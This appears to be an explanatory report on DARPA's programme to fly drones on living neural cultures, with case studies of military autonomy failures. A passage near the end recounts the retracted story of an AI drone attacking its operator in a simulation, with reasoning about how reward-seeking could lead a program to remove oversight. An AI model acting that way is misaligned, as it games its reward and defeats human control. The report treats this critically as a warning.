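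The budget is $36 million for the first two phases, and DARPA expects to make five to seven awards, which would average between $5 million and $7 million each. Phase 1 lasts 18 months and Phase 2 lasts 14. A third phase of about 10 months is "notional". DARPA has not yet invited proposals for it, and the $36 million doesn't cover it. *Researchers eye insect brain-level computing to bring low-power artificial intelligence*, a Military & Aerospace Electronics article that covered DARPA's advance notice in March 2026, gives the second and third phases a year each. Both versions add up to 42 months, so DARPA seems to have moved two months from the third phase to the second.

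These sums are small by military standards but large for this field. NSF, the US National Science Foundation, has given $2 million to each of seven civilian projects on computing with organoids and similar tissue, $14 million in total. One project uses heart muscle cells. The US Army is meanwhile spending $12 million on a silicon approach to much the same problem. Penn State's *$12M grant to build animal-inspired sensing for autonomous drones and robots* (2026) reports that its engineers will build a "digital brain" inspired by insects and small animals, for use where a drone has no connection or needs to hide its location. Other governments may also be paying for work on living processors.

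O-Circuit has two task areas, and a team can apply for either or both. In "Architecture", teams develop neural cultures that learn more and remember for longer, and test them only in a video game. In "Action", teams connect a culture to a biological odour sensor and a drone, and the culture need not be better than existing ones. DARPA intends to combine the best of both in Phase 3, probably with a single team.

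| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in Ms. Pac-Man | above 2,200 | above 16,000 |
| Time the skill must last without training | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Energy the BPU uses per day | 10 milliwatt-hours | 10 milliwatt-hours |
| Odorants detected at 1 part per million | 50 | 100 |
| Accuracy in telling odorants apart | above 70% | above 90% |
| Time to find a source up to 50 metres away | 15 minutes, one odorant | 5 minutes, two odorants |

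### Ms. Pac-Man and memory

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. DARPA says random play scores about 310 and an average person scores about 16,000 after two hours of practice. The Phase 1 target of 2,200 is therefore about 12 percent of the way from random to human play, and the Phase 2 target is the average human score. The BPU also has to play at normal speed, whereas the simulated smell task paused until the culture responded.

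DARPA concedes that cultures "do not have learning nor memory in the traditional sense" and supplies its own definitions. It defines learning as the ability to receive coded information about an environment and produce goal-directed outputs that change that environment. The definition does not mention improving with experience, so read literally it includes a thermostat, which receives a temperature and switches on the heating. DARPA partly makes up for this omission by telling teams to check whether their scores are repeatable and to compare them with those of an untrained BPU.

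To pass the memory test, a BPU must keep its ability after training stops. Teams can train it for as long as they like, but must then wait 24 hours, or 72 in Phase 2, before testing it again. During the gap they may keep it warm, fed and active, so long as it stays out of its original training environment. Even the shorter gap is 32 times as long as the 45-minute rest after which the organoids lost their skill at balancing a pole. DARPA will also accept a high score from a BPU that fails the memory test, so a team could report success at the game with a culture that loses the skill by the next day.

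DARPA says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it based the energy target on what 2 million neurons would use at the human brain's rate. A 20-watt brain uses 480 watt-hours a day, and dividing that among roughly 86 billion neurons gives about 11 milliwatt-hours for 2 million. At 10 milliwatt-hours a day, a phone battery would hold enough energy for about four years. But the target includes only the nutrients the cells consume, not the energy used by the equipment that keeps them alive.

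### Smelling and steering

For the Action half, teams must build the sensor from biological parts, such as the receptor proteins that animals smell with. They may put these receptors into the neurons themselves, grow a separate smelling organoid, or wire up a moth's antenna. Teams choose most of the odorants, each a single chemical, and the list must cover four or five categories, such as pesticides, industrial chemicals and explosives precursors. The government's test team chooses three of the odorants, and the drone will have to find their sources.

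In Phase 1 the sensor and BPU are exposed to one odorant at a time, which is much easier than picking one out of the air around a factory. In Phase 2 the drone must handle a mixture of two. The same system must pass the 50- or 100-odorant test and navigate, so a team can't build one culture to recognise smells and a simpler one to steer.

The "drone" can be a flying machine or a ground vehicle, and the BPU only has to supply directions, such as forward, back, left and right. Covering 50 metres in a straight line in 15 minutes requires an average speed of about 6 centimetres per second, and even the five-minute limit in Phase 2 requires only about 17. A culture that took 12 seconds over each decision, as some did in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, could make 75 decisions in 15 minutes but only 25 in five. The 15-minute limit therefore leaves room for a slow processor, especially on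 a ground vehicle that can stop and wait, but the five-minute limit leaves much less.

Teams must record the time, the distance, the path the drone took and how far its final position was from the real source. DARPA's table sets a limit only for the time, with no maximum error and no required number of successful runs out of ten. When someone asked what statistical criteria would apply at the demonstrations, DARPA replied that each team would define its own measurements and work on them separately with the test team. This is a sensible way to run early research, but a drone could meet the published target by reaching the source once, and one success is weak evidence of what it would do the next time.

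It is also unclear whether the BPU has to travel with the drone. According to the solicitation, the sensor and BPU "must be on board the drone" to meet the navigation target, but *Frequently Asked Questions* allows the BPU to stay on the ground. The difference matters for the programme's purpose because a BPU on the ground would be easier to keep alive but would depend on a radio link that an enemy could jam. Skinner's pigeons rode inside the missile, and he advertised their resistance to jamming as an advantage over radio control.

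### What DARPA does not ask for

DARPA asks for a drone that can search for chemicals, but does not ask for it to attack what it finds. Such a search has obvious military uses even without a warhead, such as finding a leak or a store of explosives without sending a soldier. The programme is unclassified, and DARPA has no plans to change that. It also has no concrete plans to hand the work over to the armed forces, but it left the possibility open, telling a questioner that the route would depend on progress.

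For O-Circuit, DARPA rules out any approach in which a living animal or insect does the computing, which would exclude Skinner's pigeons, but it allows tissue from animals. It also rules out computing with DNA or bacteria, and sensors whose signals bypass the BPU. When asked whether O-Circuit was heading towards "an isolated brain in a bioreactor", DARPA answered that the project does not seek to build a brain.

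DARPA's requirements omit several things that matter more to an army than to a laboratory. They set no limit on the navigation system's size, weight or total power use, and no minimum lifetime beyond the demonstration and the preparation for it. Asked whether proposals should address consistency between batches of cultures, DARPA answered that it does not judge proposals on scaling or manufacturability. It also said it would decide case by case whether a team could substitute a backup if its culture deteriorated during a demonstration. A backup grown and trained in the same way might still behave differently, so a commander could not assume that one culture's test results applied to its replacement.

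The final product DARPA expects is a "prototype protocol for creating and imprinting" a BPU. A good test of the protocol would be whether different laboratories could follow it and get processors that behave alike, but DARPA's targets do not include this test.

### The ethics clause and the control experiment

In a short, one-paragraph ethics clause, DARPA states that the technology is "still far removed from natural brains" but that the growing field could raise ethical concerns. Each proposal should therefore identify the main bioethical issues in its own approach, and teams must update that assessment from time to time, for example in their end-of-phase reports.

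This lets applicants choose which issues to discuss. A team might discuss donor consent for human cells, or whether a larger organoid could suffer, or neither. The clause does not mention weapons or human control, and it sets no threshold at which work would have to stop. The three criteria for judging the initial written proposals are understanding of the problem, ability to do the work, and budget, and they do not include ethics. The rules for work on animals are stricter, requiring approval from the institution's animal committee and then from an Army review office before the work can begin.

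One questioner asked whether the tests would include a control to show whether the cells or the software had learned, using a fixed decoder and a passive, non-living material in place of the BPU. DARPA neither committed to this control nor rejected it. It replied that it would provide the test framework at the start of the programme and that teams could help fine-tune the game.

DARPA requires teams to supply data showing that the BPU is responsible for the system's outputs, but the teams and the test team will agree later on what data to share. The comparison with an untrained BPU could also help show this if both cultures use the same decoder, but the published documents do not specify whether this is required.

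### Where the programme stands

Proposals were due on 20 May 2026, and DARPA planned to hear presentations from the selected teams in mid-July. News coverage showed no sign of an award by early October, although DARPA may have signed agreements without announcing them. The first demonstrations are due 16 months after the awards. If the agreements began in October 2026, those demonstrations would take place around February 2028, and the Phase 2 demonstrations around March 2029. The test team comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Teams will have to fit their BPUs to a drone that the government provides, even if they own the same model, so a culture that has adapted to the quirks of one drone will have to work on another. Outside teams can also apply to compete.

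## Could a living processor work inside a weapon?

DARPA's main argument for putting neurons on a drone is that they would save energy. The cells use almost none, but a flying drone spends most of its battery on its rotors, so a more efficient processor saves little. The equipment that keeps the cells alive can easily use more energy than they save. The argument is stronger for a sensor that sits on the ground for weeks, although today's life-support equipment would drain any battery a soldier could carry.

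### The case for neurons

Hogan and colleagues, who work at Cortical Labs, write that biological neurons need a fraction of a percent of the power and training examples that AI systems do. FinalSpark, a Swiss company that lets researchers use brain organoids remotely, claims its processors use about a million times less energy than digital chips, according to The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*. Both companies have a commercial interest in claiming large savings. Zhou and colleagues consider a direct comparison impossible for now because nobody knows how much computing a neuron does.

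Learning from few examples would help a drone that met something new in flight. The simulated smell experiment gives some evidence that living cultures can learn this way, since they outscored an artificial network given the same small number of training steps. But engineers can train an artificial network in a simulator for weeks and then load the result onto every drone. Fast learning is therefore an advantage only when nobody could have known before take-off what the drone would need to learn.

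Neurons might also cope better with noise. *Brain Organoid Computing* (2025) claims that conventional processors struggle with decisions based on complex and uncertain data. Animals make such decisions with unreliable nerve cells, and a moth can follow a broken trail of scent to a mate. But the moth has a whole brain that evolved for the purpose, and the smell in the grid experiment had no gaps. Ordinary autopilots also already combine imperfect readings from gyroscopes and satellite receivers many times a second. It is reasonable to hope that neural cultures will tolerate noise, but there is little evidence for it so far.

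Any onboard processor, including the Harpy's ordinary electronics, lets a drone keep working when an enemy jams its radio, so resistance to jamming is not in itself a reason to use neurons. Neurons would help only if they let a drone do more computing than its battery could otherwise power.

### Giordano's argument for brain-like machines

James Giordano's *Beyond Mechanistic Control* (2025) makes a different military case, about the quality of a machine's decisions. Giordano directs a centre on disruptive technology and future warfare at the US National Defense University, though the essay gives his own views. He discusses "neuromorphically-based" AI, meaning machines that process information more as a brain does. He does not mention living tissue or say what hardware these machines would run on.

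Giordano contrasts these machines with "mechanistic" AI, in which input A leads to process B and then to output C. A mechanistic weapon might recognise targets by visual features its designers chose in advance, and fail when it meets something unfamiliar. A brain-like one would weigh many kinds of information before acting. His example is an unmanned vehicle that has to identify and engage a target. It combines camera images, intercepted messages, patterns of behaviour, its surroundings and the terms of its mission, and acts only when the combination meets its criteria. With experience, it keeps adjusting how much weight it gives each kind of information. He expects such a system to raise fewer false alarms.

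Giordano offers no test results, and he overstates the contrast with ordinary artificial networks. Each unit in those networks already adds up weighted inputs and responds to the total, and engineers can feed one network both images and messages. The real difference is that his machine keeps learning after deployment. He acknowledges that a check at one time "may not predict behavior under different conditions", and that the machine's accumulated experience may be difficult to audit, modify or reset.

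Giordano's warnings apply to neural cultures better than his promises do. Engineers could reset a neuromorphic chip after a mission, but not a culture. No published culture has combined nearly as wide a range of information as the system in his example. Giordano would start with intelligence analysis, where a person makes the final decision, and widen the machine's autonomy only as oversight improved.

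### What a flying drone would save

DARPA's energy target, which counts only the cells' nutrients, is 10 milliwatt-hours a day, or an average of 0.42 milliwatts. Two million ordinary neurons would use about that much, so the target doesn't require unusually efficient ones.

Zhou and colleagues logged the power use of 67 CL1 machines over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, about 54,000 times DARPA's figure for the cells. Only one reading in a hundred was below 10.6 watts. These readings cover both the life support and the electronics that stimulate the cells and record their activity, but they don't include separate figures for the heater, pumps or computer.

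Published figures for the CL1's power use have varied widely. Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* gives "just a few watts", citing the company's website. The Next Web first reported 850 to 1,000 watts per machine, then issued a correction in August 2026 because that figure was for a full rack. Cortical Labs now says each machine uses about 25 watts, which fits the measurements.

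Zhou and colleagues compare their result with a typical workstation with a graphics processor, which uses around 600 watts. For a drone, the comparison should be with its onboard computer, which is much smaller. *MAVBench* (2019) reports measurements of a 3DR Solo, a popular off-the-shelf drone, in which the rotors used most of the power and the computer only a small portion. The table covers a 30-minute flight by a hypothetical small quadcopter that draws 300 watts in total, with the computer using either 3 or 24 percent. The 300 watts and both percentages are assumptions for illustration, and the higher percentage favors the neurons because it gives them more power to save.

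| | Power | Energy in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole drone | 300 W | 150 Wh |
| Its computer, at 3 percent | 9 W | 4.5 Wh |
| Its computer, at 24 percent | 72 W | 36 Wh |
| A CL1, at the measured median | 22.7 W | 11.4 Wh |
| The cells alone, at DARPA's target | 0.00042 W | 0.0002 Wh |

A processor that used no energy and weighed nothing would lengthen the flight by just under a minute at the 3 percent end and by about nine and a half minutes at the 24 percent end. Replacing the computer with a CL1 would shorten the flight by over a minute at the low end. At the high end, it would lengthen the flight by about six minutes, but only if the culture could do everything a 72-watt computer does. These estimates also ignore the weight of the CL1, which is the size of a shoebox, and a heavier drone needs more power from its rotors.

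DARPA currently estimates that its test drone will carry 10 pounds (4.5 kilograms), which is probably enough for a compact life-support system. A drone that can lift that much draws several times the power assumed here. If its computer were no bigger, the computer would use an even smaller share of the power, and any saving would be smaller too.

The CL1 is a laboratory machine, and a version built for flight could use much less energy. Zhou and colleagues changed their cultures' fluid only three times a week, so a culture could go without fresh nutrients for half an hour. An insulated chamber that was warm at launch would lose little heat in that time. The drone might need to carry only the chip, its electronics and a small heater, and leave the rest of the life support at its base. A living processor could then probably fly without using much energy, but it could save at most the share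 of the drone's energy that the computer uses now.

A slow processor can waste far more energy than an efficient one saves, because a hovering drone's rotors keep drawing power while it waits for a decision. In a *MAVBench* test where the drone had to work out its own position from sensor data, making the processor five times faster cut the drone's total energy use to just over a quarter, because the drone could fly faster and finish sooner. For the 300-watt quadcopter, a search that took DARPA's full 15 minutes would use 75 watt-hours, and one that took 5 minutes would use 25. The 50 watt-hours saved is more than even the 72-watt computer uses in half an hour. A ground vehicle would avoid most of this loss because it uses little energy while standing still.

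### A sensor left for weeks

DARPA's concern about limited power applies more to a sensor left beside a road for a month than to a drone that returns to recharge after half an hour. The sensor has no rotors, so its processor may use most of the battery's power. The sensor would become part of a weapon only if it triggered one, as the sensor in a mine does.

Over 30 days, a 9-watt computer running continuously would use about 6.5 kilowatt-hours. Two million neurons alone would use 0.3 watt-hours, roughly a fiftieth of a phone battery's charge. But a CL1, which includes the equipment that keeps its neurons alive, would use 16 kilowatt-hours. Supplying that much energy would take about 80 kilograms of lithium batteries.

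Much of the difficulty is keeping the cells warm. Zhou and colleagues keep their human cells at 37 °C, and the 0.42 milliwatts of heat the cells produce will not maintain that temperature outdoors. If a small insulated chamber lost 0.05 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside, its heater would need 1.35 watts at an outdoor temperature of 10 °C. That is more than 3,000 times what the cells use, or almost a kilowatt-hour a month. On a day above 37 °C the chamber would need cooling, which is harder. Cultures of insect neurons, which DARPA also allows, might need less heating because insect cells generally live at lower temperatures.

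The food would weigh very little. A culture on one of the chips that Zhou and colleagues use sits in about a millilitre of fluid, so replacing half of it three times a week takes less than 10 millilitres a month. The engineering problem is keeping the fluid sterile and fresh and delivering it without a technician. The air around the cells must contain 5 percent carbon dioxide, so the sensor would also need a gas supply or a different fluid.

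A chip can also sleep to save energy. If the 9-watt computer woke for one second in every minute, it would average 0.15 watts and use about 108 watt-hours in the month, plus a little for whatever woke it. The cells need warmth and food constantly. To compete on energy, the living sensor's life support and electronics would together have to average less than about 0.15 watts, roughly 1/150 of what a CL1 uses. Otherwise the cells would need to do something valuable that the chip could not.

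### Shelf life, shaking and wiring

Cortical Labs says the CL1 keeps neurons alive for up to six months. A missile can be stored in a crate for years without power. An army that wanted 1,000 living processors ready at all times would have to grow at least 2,000 a year, or nearly 40 a week. If each needed as much power as a CL1, the stock would draw about 23 kilowatts continuously. Live Science reports that each CL1 costs about $35,000 and also requires trained staff and laboratory space, which the army's stock would need too.

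Zhou and colleagues freeze their neurons before the cells spend 60 days maturing on a chip, so their method does not store a trained processor. An army could keep frozen vials and start growing processors two months before an operation, but the vials would be no use against a surprise attack. Each new culture would also have to learn its task.

The effect of vibration is harder to judge because researchers have mostly tested cultures in still, warm laboratories, but there is good reason to expect problems. The CL1's electrodes pick up signals measured in microvolts (millionths of a volt), and a drone's motors produce strong electrical interference. Hogan and colleagues note that the recordings depend partly on how far the cells are from the electrodes. If a hard landing shifted the tissue slightly, the decoder might receive a different pattern from the same cells. Skinner's team tested its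 pigeons under rough conditions, but DARPA's published targets include no such tests.

A living processor in a weapon would have to survive rougher transport, with less help, than one moved between laboratories, and even that move takes planning. DARPA has scheduled rehearsals for shipping the BPUs to its West Coast test site and preparing them there, and it does not require them to be in working order while they travel. During a demonstration, an onboard system may feed the BPUs, but technicians may not add nutrients by hand.

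The connection between cells and electronics limits how much information a culture can receive. Hogan and colleagues give a maximum of 200 pulses per second on each CL1 electrode, so 60 usable electrodes can deliver at most 12,000 pulses per second. A black-and-white camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames per second produces more than 9 million brightness values per second. Software could reduce the picture to a few numbers that mean, for example, "vehicle, left of centre", but then a conventional chip would be doing most of the visual processing. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) makes the same point about organoids, which process information in parallel on a scale that their few electrodes cannot match. Smell is a better fit than vision because a few dozen receptor signals may be enough.

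Mass production is another problem. A factory can make thousands of chips to one design and reject those that fail a standard test. But according to *Beyond Silicon*, no two organoids have identical structure or wiring. Processors grown by the same recipe would therefore be similar but not identical, so an army couldn't assume that test results for one applied to another, and a spare might not behave like the processor it replaced.

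### What silicon offers instead

Neuromorphic chips compete directly with neural cultures because they are also designed to save energy but don't need life support. These silicon chips already use notably less energy than conventional computers, according to *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, a paper focused on living tissue. They also start when switched on, and every copy can begin from the same settings.

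DARPA acknowledges "impressive advances" in neuromorphic computing but considers it limited, because the chips imitate neural structures imperfectly, are hard to scale up, and copy biological processes that researchers only partly understand. DARPA would avoid the copying by using real neurons, which can also assemble and repair themselves. This is a fair argument for research but a much weaker one for weapons, because poor understanding of how neurons compute is as much a problem when the neurons are real. An engineer who builds a chip on a wrong theory of the brain still has the circuit diagram and can find out why the chip failed.

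Instead of a living processor, a drone might carry the kind of computing system that Penn State is developing with a $12 million US Army grant. Penn State says its engineers took ideas from animals such as locusts and owls, whose small brains filter out irrelevant sights and sounds. Wooram Lee, one of the project's leaders, says a drone's computing system uses most of its power to convert sensor signals into digital numbers. The team wants to skip that step and process the signals as continuously varying currents.

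The proposed design would sort radio waves from nearby electronic devices using a structure modelled on the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sounds by pitch. The resulting currents would pass to transistors made with graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Like certain neurons, these transistors would respond only when two or more inputs arrived almost together, which would filter out much of the noise. The drones would also communicate by hiding messages in signals that an eavesdropper would mistake for random noise.

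The Penn State team has proposed this design but has not yet shown that it works. The team plans to hold a demonstration every year and build up from a single prototype to swarms of drones. The design is meant to offer the benefits that DARPA wants from neurons, including low power use and operation without a connection, and it needs no nutrient fluid. Penn State does not describe its system as a weapon, but its choice of sensor is closer to existing weapons than DARPA's is. The Harpy already finds targets by their radio emissions.

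*Beyond Silicon* treats living processors as a complement to electronics, suited to work that needs high sensitivity or compatibility with the body, because they lack the speed and "deterministic reliability" of electronic hardware. Present evidence broadly supports this view, so a military buyer with a fixed budget would choose an electronic chip to guide a drone.

### Smelling, steering and choosing a target

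Living tissue has the best prospects as a chemical sensor, but such a sensor doesn't need a living processor. Animals detect faint odours with receptor proteins that engineers can use, and DARPA does not require the sensing part to be alive. A conventional chip could read a moth's antenna or a layer of receptors and identify what was in the air. DARPA's rules exclude that arrangement from O-Circuit because the programme exists to develop the BPU, but an army that only wanted to find explosives would have no reason to avoid it. The programme's target is 50 odorants at one part per million, which no team has yet reported meeting with a neural culture.

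A neural culture used as a navigation aid would suggest a direction while ordinary electronics kept the drone in the air. The evidence that cultures can navigate is limited to a simulated grid, where the best-performing ones still got almost half their moves wrong in the last round. Cortical Labs' robot dog suggests that a culture can also steer a physical machine, but does not show how well. Within a few years, a demonstration could plausibly show a slow ground vehicle finding a strong, steady smell in a calm room. Flying reliably through wind towards a weak source would be much harder.

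The published experiments don't show that a living processor could choose targets. The character in Doom fired at enemies, but it is unclear from the report how much the neurons contributed. The Braille experiment is closer to recognition, since organoids received patterns from a touch sensor and software sorted their responses with up to 83 percent accuracy. But every pattern was a Braille character, while a weapon meets many things outside its categories and must not attack them.

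Even taken at face value, 83 percent accuracy would be far too low for a weapon. Suppose a drone watches 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are military targets, and classifies 83 percent of each kind correctly. It would select about 8 of the targets and 168 civilian vehicles, so roughly 95 percent of the vehicles it selected would be civilian. A better decoder or more organoids might raise the accuracy, but the error rate on civilian vehicles would have to fall from 17 percent to about 0.1 percent before they made up only one in ten of those selected.

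A designer might use the culture only for steering and leave the choice of target to a person or a tested chip. That division could work in a drone with a camera and a separate trigger, but not in one that follows a vapour and explodes on arrival, because steering that drone also determines its target.

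## How do today's military drones behave unpredictably?

Electronic weapons already surprise the people who use them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and in 2025 one of the US Navy's autonomous boats ran into another during a test. The published accounts of these cases give no sign that the machines were learning while they operated. This record is the right baseline for judging a living processor, because no weapon is perfectly predictable.

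### Three senses of "unpredictable"

People use "unpredictable" to describe quite different faults. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) explains that Holland Michel also divides predictability into technical and operational kinds.

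A weapon is technically unpredictable if it performs its task less accurately or reliably than it did in tests or earlier use. This is ordinary unreliability. For example, if a bad connector makes a drone's motor cut out on one flight in fifty, regardless of the surroundings, the makers may know the exact cause but still can't predict which flight will fail.

Operational unpredictability is uncertainty about what a weapon will do on a particular mission. Even if the radar-hunting Harpy worked perfectly every time, its crew could not say which radar it would hit, because that depends on who switches one on. The uncertainty grows with range and endurance. The Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter munition, can fly 10 kilometres and stay up for 30 minutes. If an operator released one to search by itself, with no other limits, it could strike anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres in the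 next half hour. For the larger Israeli Harop, which has a range of 200 kilometres and can fly for nine hours, the area would be nearly the size of Greece.

A weapon lacks understandability if people can see what it does but not why. Similarly, a neural network on a factory line might sort parts correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, although no engineer can explain how. Its behaviour is easy to predict as long as the parts and lighting stay the same. But people who don't know which features the network relies on can't tell which changes would affect its accuracy.

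A change in surroundings can also make a drone less reliable, even if the drone itself stays the same. Suppose a drone misidentifies 2 percent of vehicles in clear air and 30 percent in smoke. If a tenth of the vehicles it sees are in smoke, its overall error rate is 4.8 percent. If half are, the rate is 16 percent. An army that tested the drone only in clear air would correctly measure 2 percent but badly underestimate the error rate on the battlefield. Bode and Watts cite the view that predictability depends less on the technology alone than on how it interacts with a specific environment.

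### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system, not a drone, but investigators have documented its failures unusually well. In March 2003 a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing airmen Kevin Main and David Williams. Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar. The following week a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) names all three men killed.

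According to Energy Daily, the Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a device that answers a radio query with a code, had failed. The Patriot battery should still have picked up a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to recognise the reply. With no sign that the aircraft was friendly, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. No Iraqi aircraft was flying with such a missile, but the criteria for identifying one were generic, and the Tornado's path as it descended to land fitted them.

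The crew fired on that classification. The RAF board noted that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited a short time. Having a human make the decision did not prevent the error, because the crew had little time and good reason to believe the screen.

The computer's rule was easy to understand, and the computer seems to have applied it as written, but the rule did not suit a sky full of friendly aircraft. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, also investigated. Fox News reported that the task force blamed well-known but uncorrected IFF problems and the difficulty of tracking one incoming missile among hundreds of friendly aircraft.

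The military already knew that IFF was unreliable, so at least part of the Patriot disaster was foreseeable. This complicates a claim that Holland Michel made when UNIDIR released a later report of his. He said that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable", which may be true of some failures.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot engagements, which with two shootdowns implies about 11 engagements in all. The Defense Science Board called the system's missile defence a "substantial success". Both judgements can be right, because friendly flights can far outnumber enemy missiles. Assume, for illustration, that a battery's radar watches 1,000 friendly flights and nine enemy missiles. If the system classifies 99.8 percent of the friendly flights correctly, it will still fire on two of them, and those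 two will make up 18 percent of its engagements. A test that consisted mostly of incoming missiles would have missed this danger.

### The Navy's boats

The US Navy wants a fleet of boats that can move in swarms without human command. In August 2025, David Jeans of Reuters reported a series of setbacks, including a test off California in which one boat stalled unexpectedly (The Japan Times, 2025). While officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. One boat came from Saronic and the other from its rival BlackSea Technologies.

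A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when it suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. In StratNews Global's version of the report, an unnamed person blamed both accidents on software failures and human error. The failures included breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomous software.

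Dawn (2025), carrying the same report, adds that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied the autonomous software. The pause followed the collision, but this does not show that L3Harris's software caused it. The Pentagon did not answer Reuters's questions about the causes, so it is unclear whether the second boat failed to detect the first, detected it too late, or received no working command to turn.

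A stall is simply a reliability problem. The collision is more worrying because a stationary boat is one of the most common obstacles at sea. Tests are meant to find such faults, though, and Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Many attack drones in Ukraine have a pilot who watches the drone's camera over a radio link. The link is most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres of the flight, where the drone drops behind trees or buildings and comes closer to enemy jammers. Terminal guidance covers this stretch by having software on the drone follow a vehicle that the pilot has marked on the screen, without further help from the pilot. Both armies have put such software on some of their drones.

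A simple tracker stores the small patch of the picture that contains the vehicle. In each new frame it finds the best match, steers the drone to keep that match in the centre, and updates the stored patch. The updates let it follow a vehicle that turns or appears larger as the drone approaches, but they also let mistakes build up. If a tree hides half the vehicle for a moment, the new patch includes part of the tree, and the tracker may soon be following the tree.

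Very small error rates matter because the tracker makes so many matches. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last 400 metres in 20 seconds, which at 25 frames per second means 500 matches. If each match had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping to the wrong object, the chance of staying on the target throughout would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. Real errors are not independent, because they cluster around smoke, shadows and similar vehicles, so this figure is only an illustration.

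A drone that tracks and attacks a target chosen by a person is not an autonomous weapon. But if its tracker switches to a vehicle next to the target, the drone attacks something that nobody selected.

There seems to be no reliable public count of how often this happened in Ukraine in 2025 or 2026. Films of successful strikes can't provide one. At most, a film shows that the tracker worked on one flight, and often it's unclear whether the tracker or the pilot was steering at the end. A useful count would include every launch and would separate tracking errors from failures caused by jamming, gunfire or faulty warheads.

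Bode and Watts had the same difficulty with the previous generation of loitering munitions. They catalogued 24 types and found references to AI in only two, the Kargu-2 and the Lancet-3. They could not establish how much control operators really had. Their catalogue dates from 2023 and provides little information about current software, but evidence is still hard to get because armies have good reasons to hide failures that an enemy could exploit.

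### Two stories that went too far

In June 2023 news outlets reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. The story came from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society described the talk in a blog post. The drone supposedly attacked because the operator was trying to override its mission, according to the press account reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (2023).

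Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke" and that the simulation was a "thought experiment" (Aviacionline, 2023). According to the society's correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), the idea had come from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the reasoning behind it is sound but incomplete. If a program earns points for destroying targets and its operator sometimes forbids an attack, the program could score more without the operator. However, it could learn this by trial and error only in a simulator that let it attack the operator and kept awarding points afterwards. The story is a useful warning about badly chosen scoring rules, but not evidence of how any drone has behaved.

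The other story comes from Libya, where forces allied to the government attacked retreating militias in March 2020. In a 2021 report of more than 500 pages, a United Nations panel of experts devoted one paragraph to describing the Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel wrote that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Media coverage presented this as the first time a drone had attacked soldiers by itself.

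Bode and Watts point out that the paragraph does not say outright that a Kargu-2 killed or injured anyone, or that one was operating in its autonomous mode. Working without a data link would not show that a drone had chosen its own target. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised in 2018 that an operator could enter a target's coordinates and let the drone attack by itself. Such an attack needs no link, but a person has still chosen the place. The panel also wrote of a capability to "find" targets, which suggests more autonomy, but it gave no evidence of a particular strike in which a drone had found its own target.

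STM's denial is weak evidence too. Before the panel's report, the company sold the Kargu-2 as an "autonomous" attack drone with machine learning. Afterwards, it said that the drone could not attack until an operator pressed a button. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its wording rather than the drone. The Kargu-2 may have been able to select and attack a target in 2020, but nobody has publicly established that it did.

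### Why fixed software still causes surprises

Even a program that does not learn can receive inputs its designers never tested. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) concludes that all autonomous systems are vulnerable to problems with data. The most common problems are missing data, poor data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in the field. UNIDIR (2021) therefore warns that a system may perform worse in real use than in testing.

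Jamming causes the first three problems. Satellite navigation signals are so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter can drown them out, and a more elaborate one can imitate them and give the drone a false position. Without satellites, a drone can estimate its position from accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. A constant accelerometer error *b* produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared would put a drone 18 metres off after one minute and 450 metres off after five. A camera that recognises landmarks can correct this, but it helps much less over open water or snow.

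If jamming cuts the radio link instead, the drone follows a sensible preset rule, such as flying home. But if it is also receiving false navigation signals, it may fly to the wrong "home", and the operator, having lost contact, can't see that this is happening.

An enemy can also exploit a response that is too predictable. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan reportedly turned old Antonov biplanes into remotely piloted bait. Armenian air defences tracked the biplanes with radar, and Harop munitions then struck the radars. A commander wants to be able to predict what her weapons will do without anyone else being able to, and those aims can conflict.

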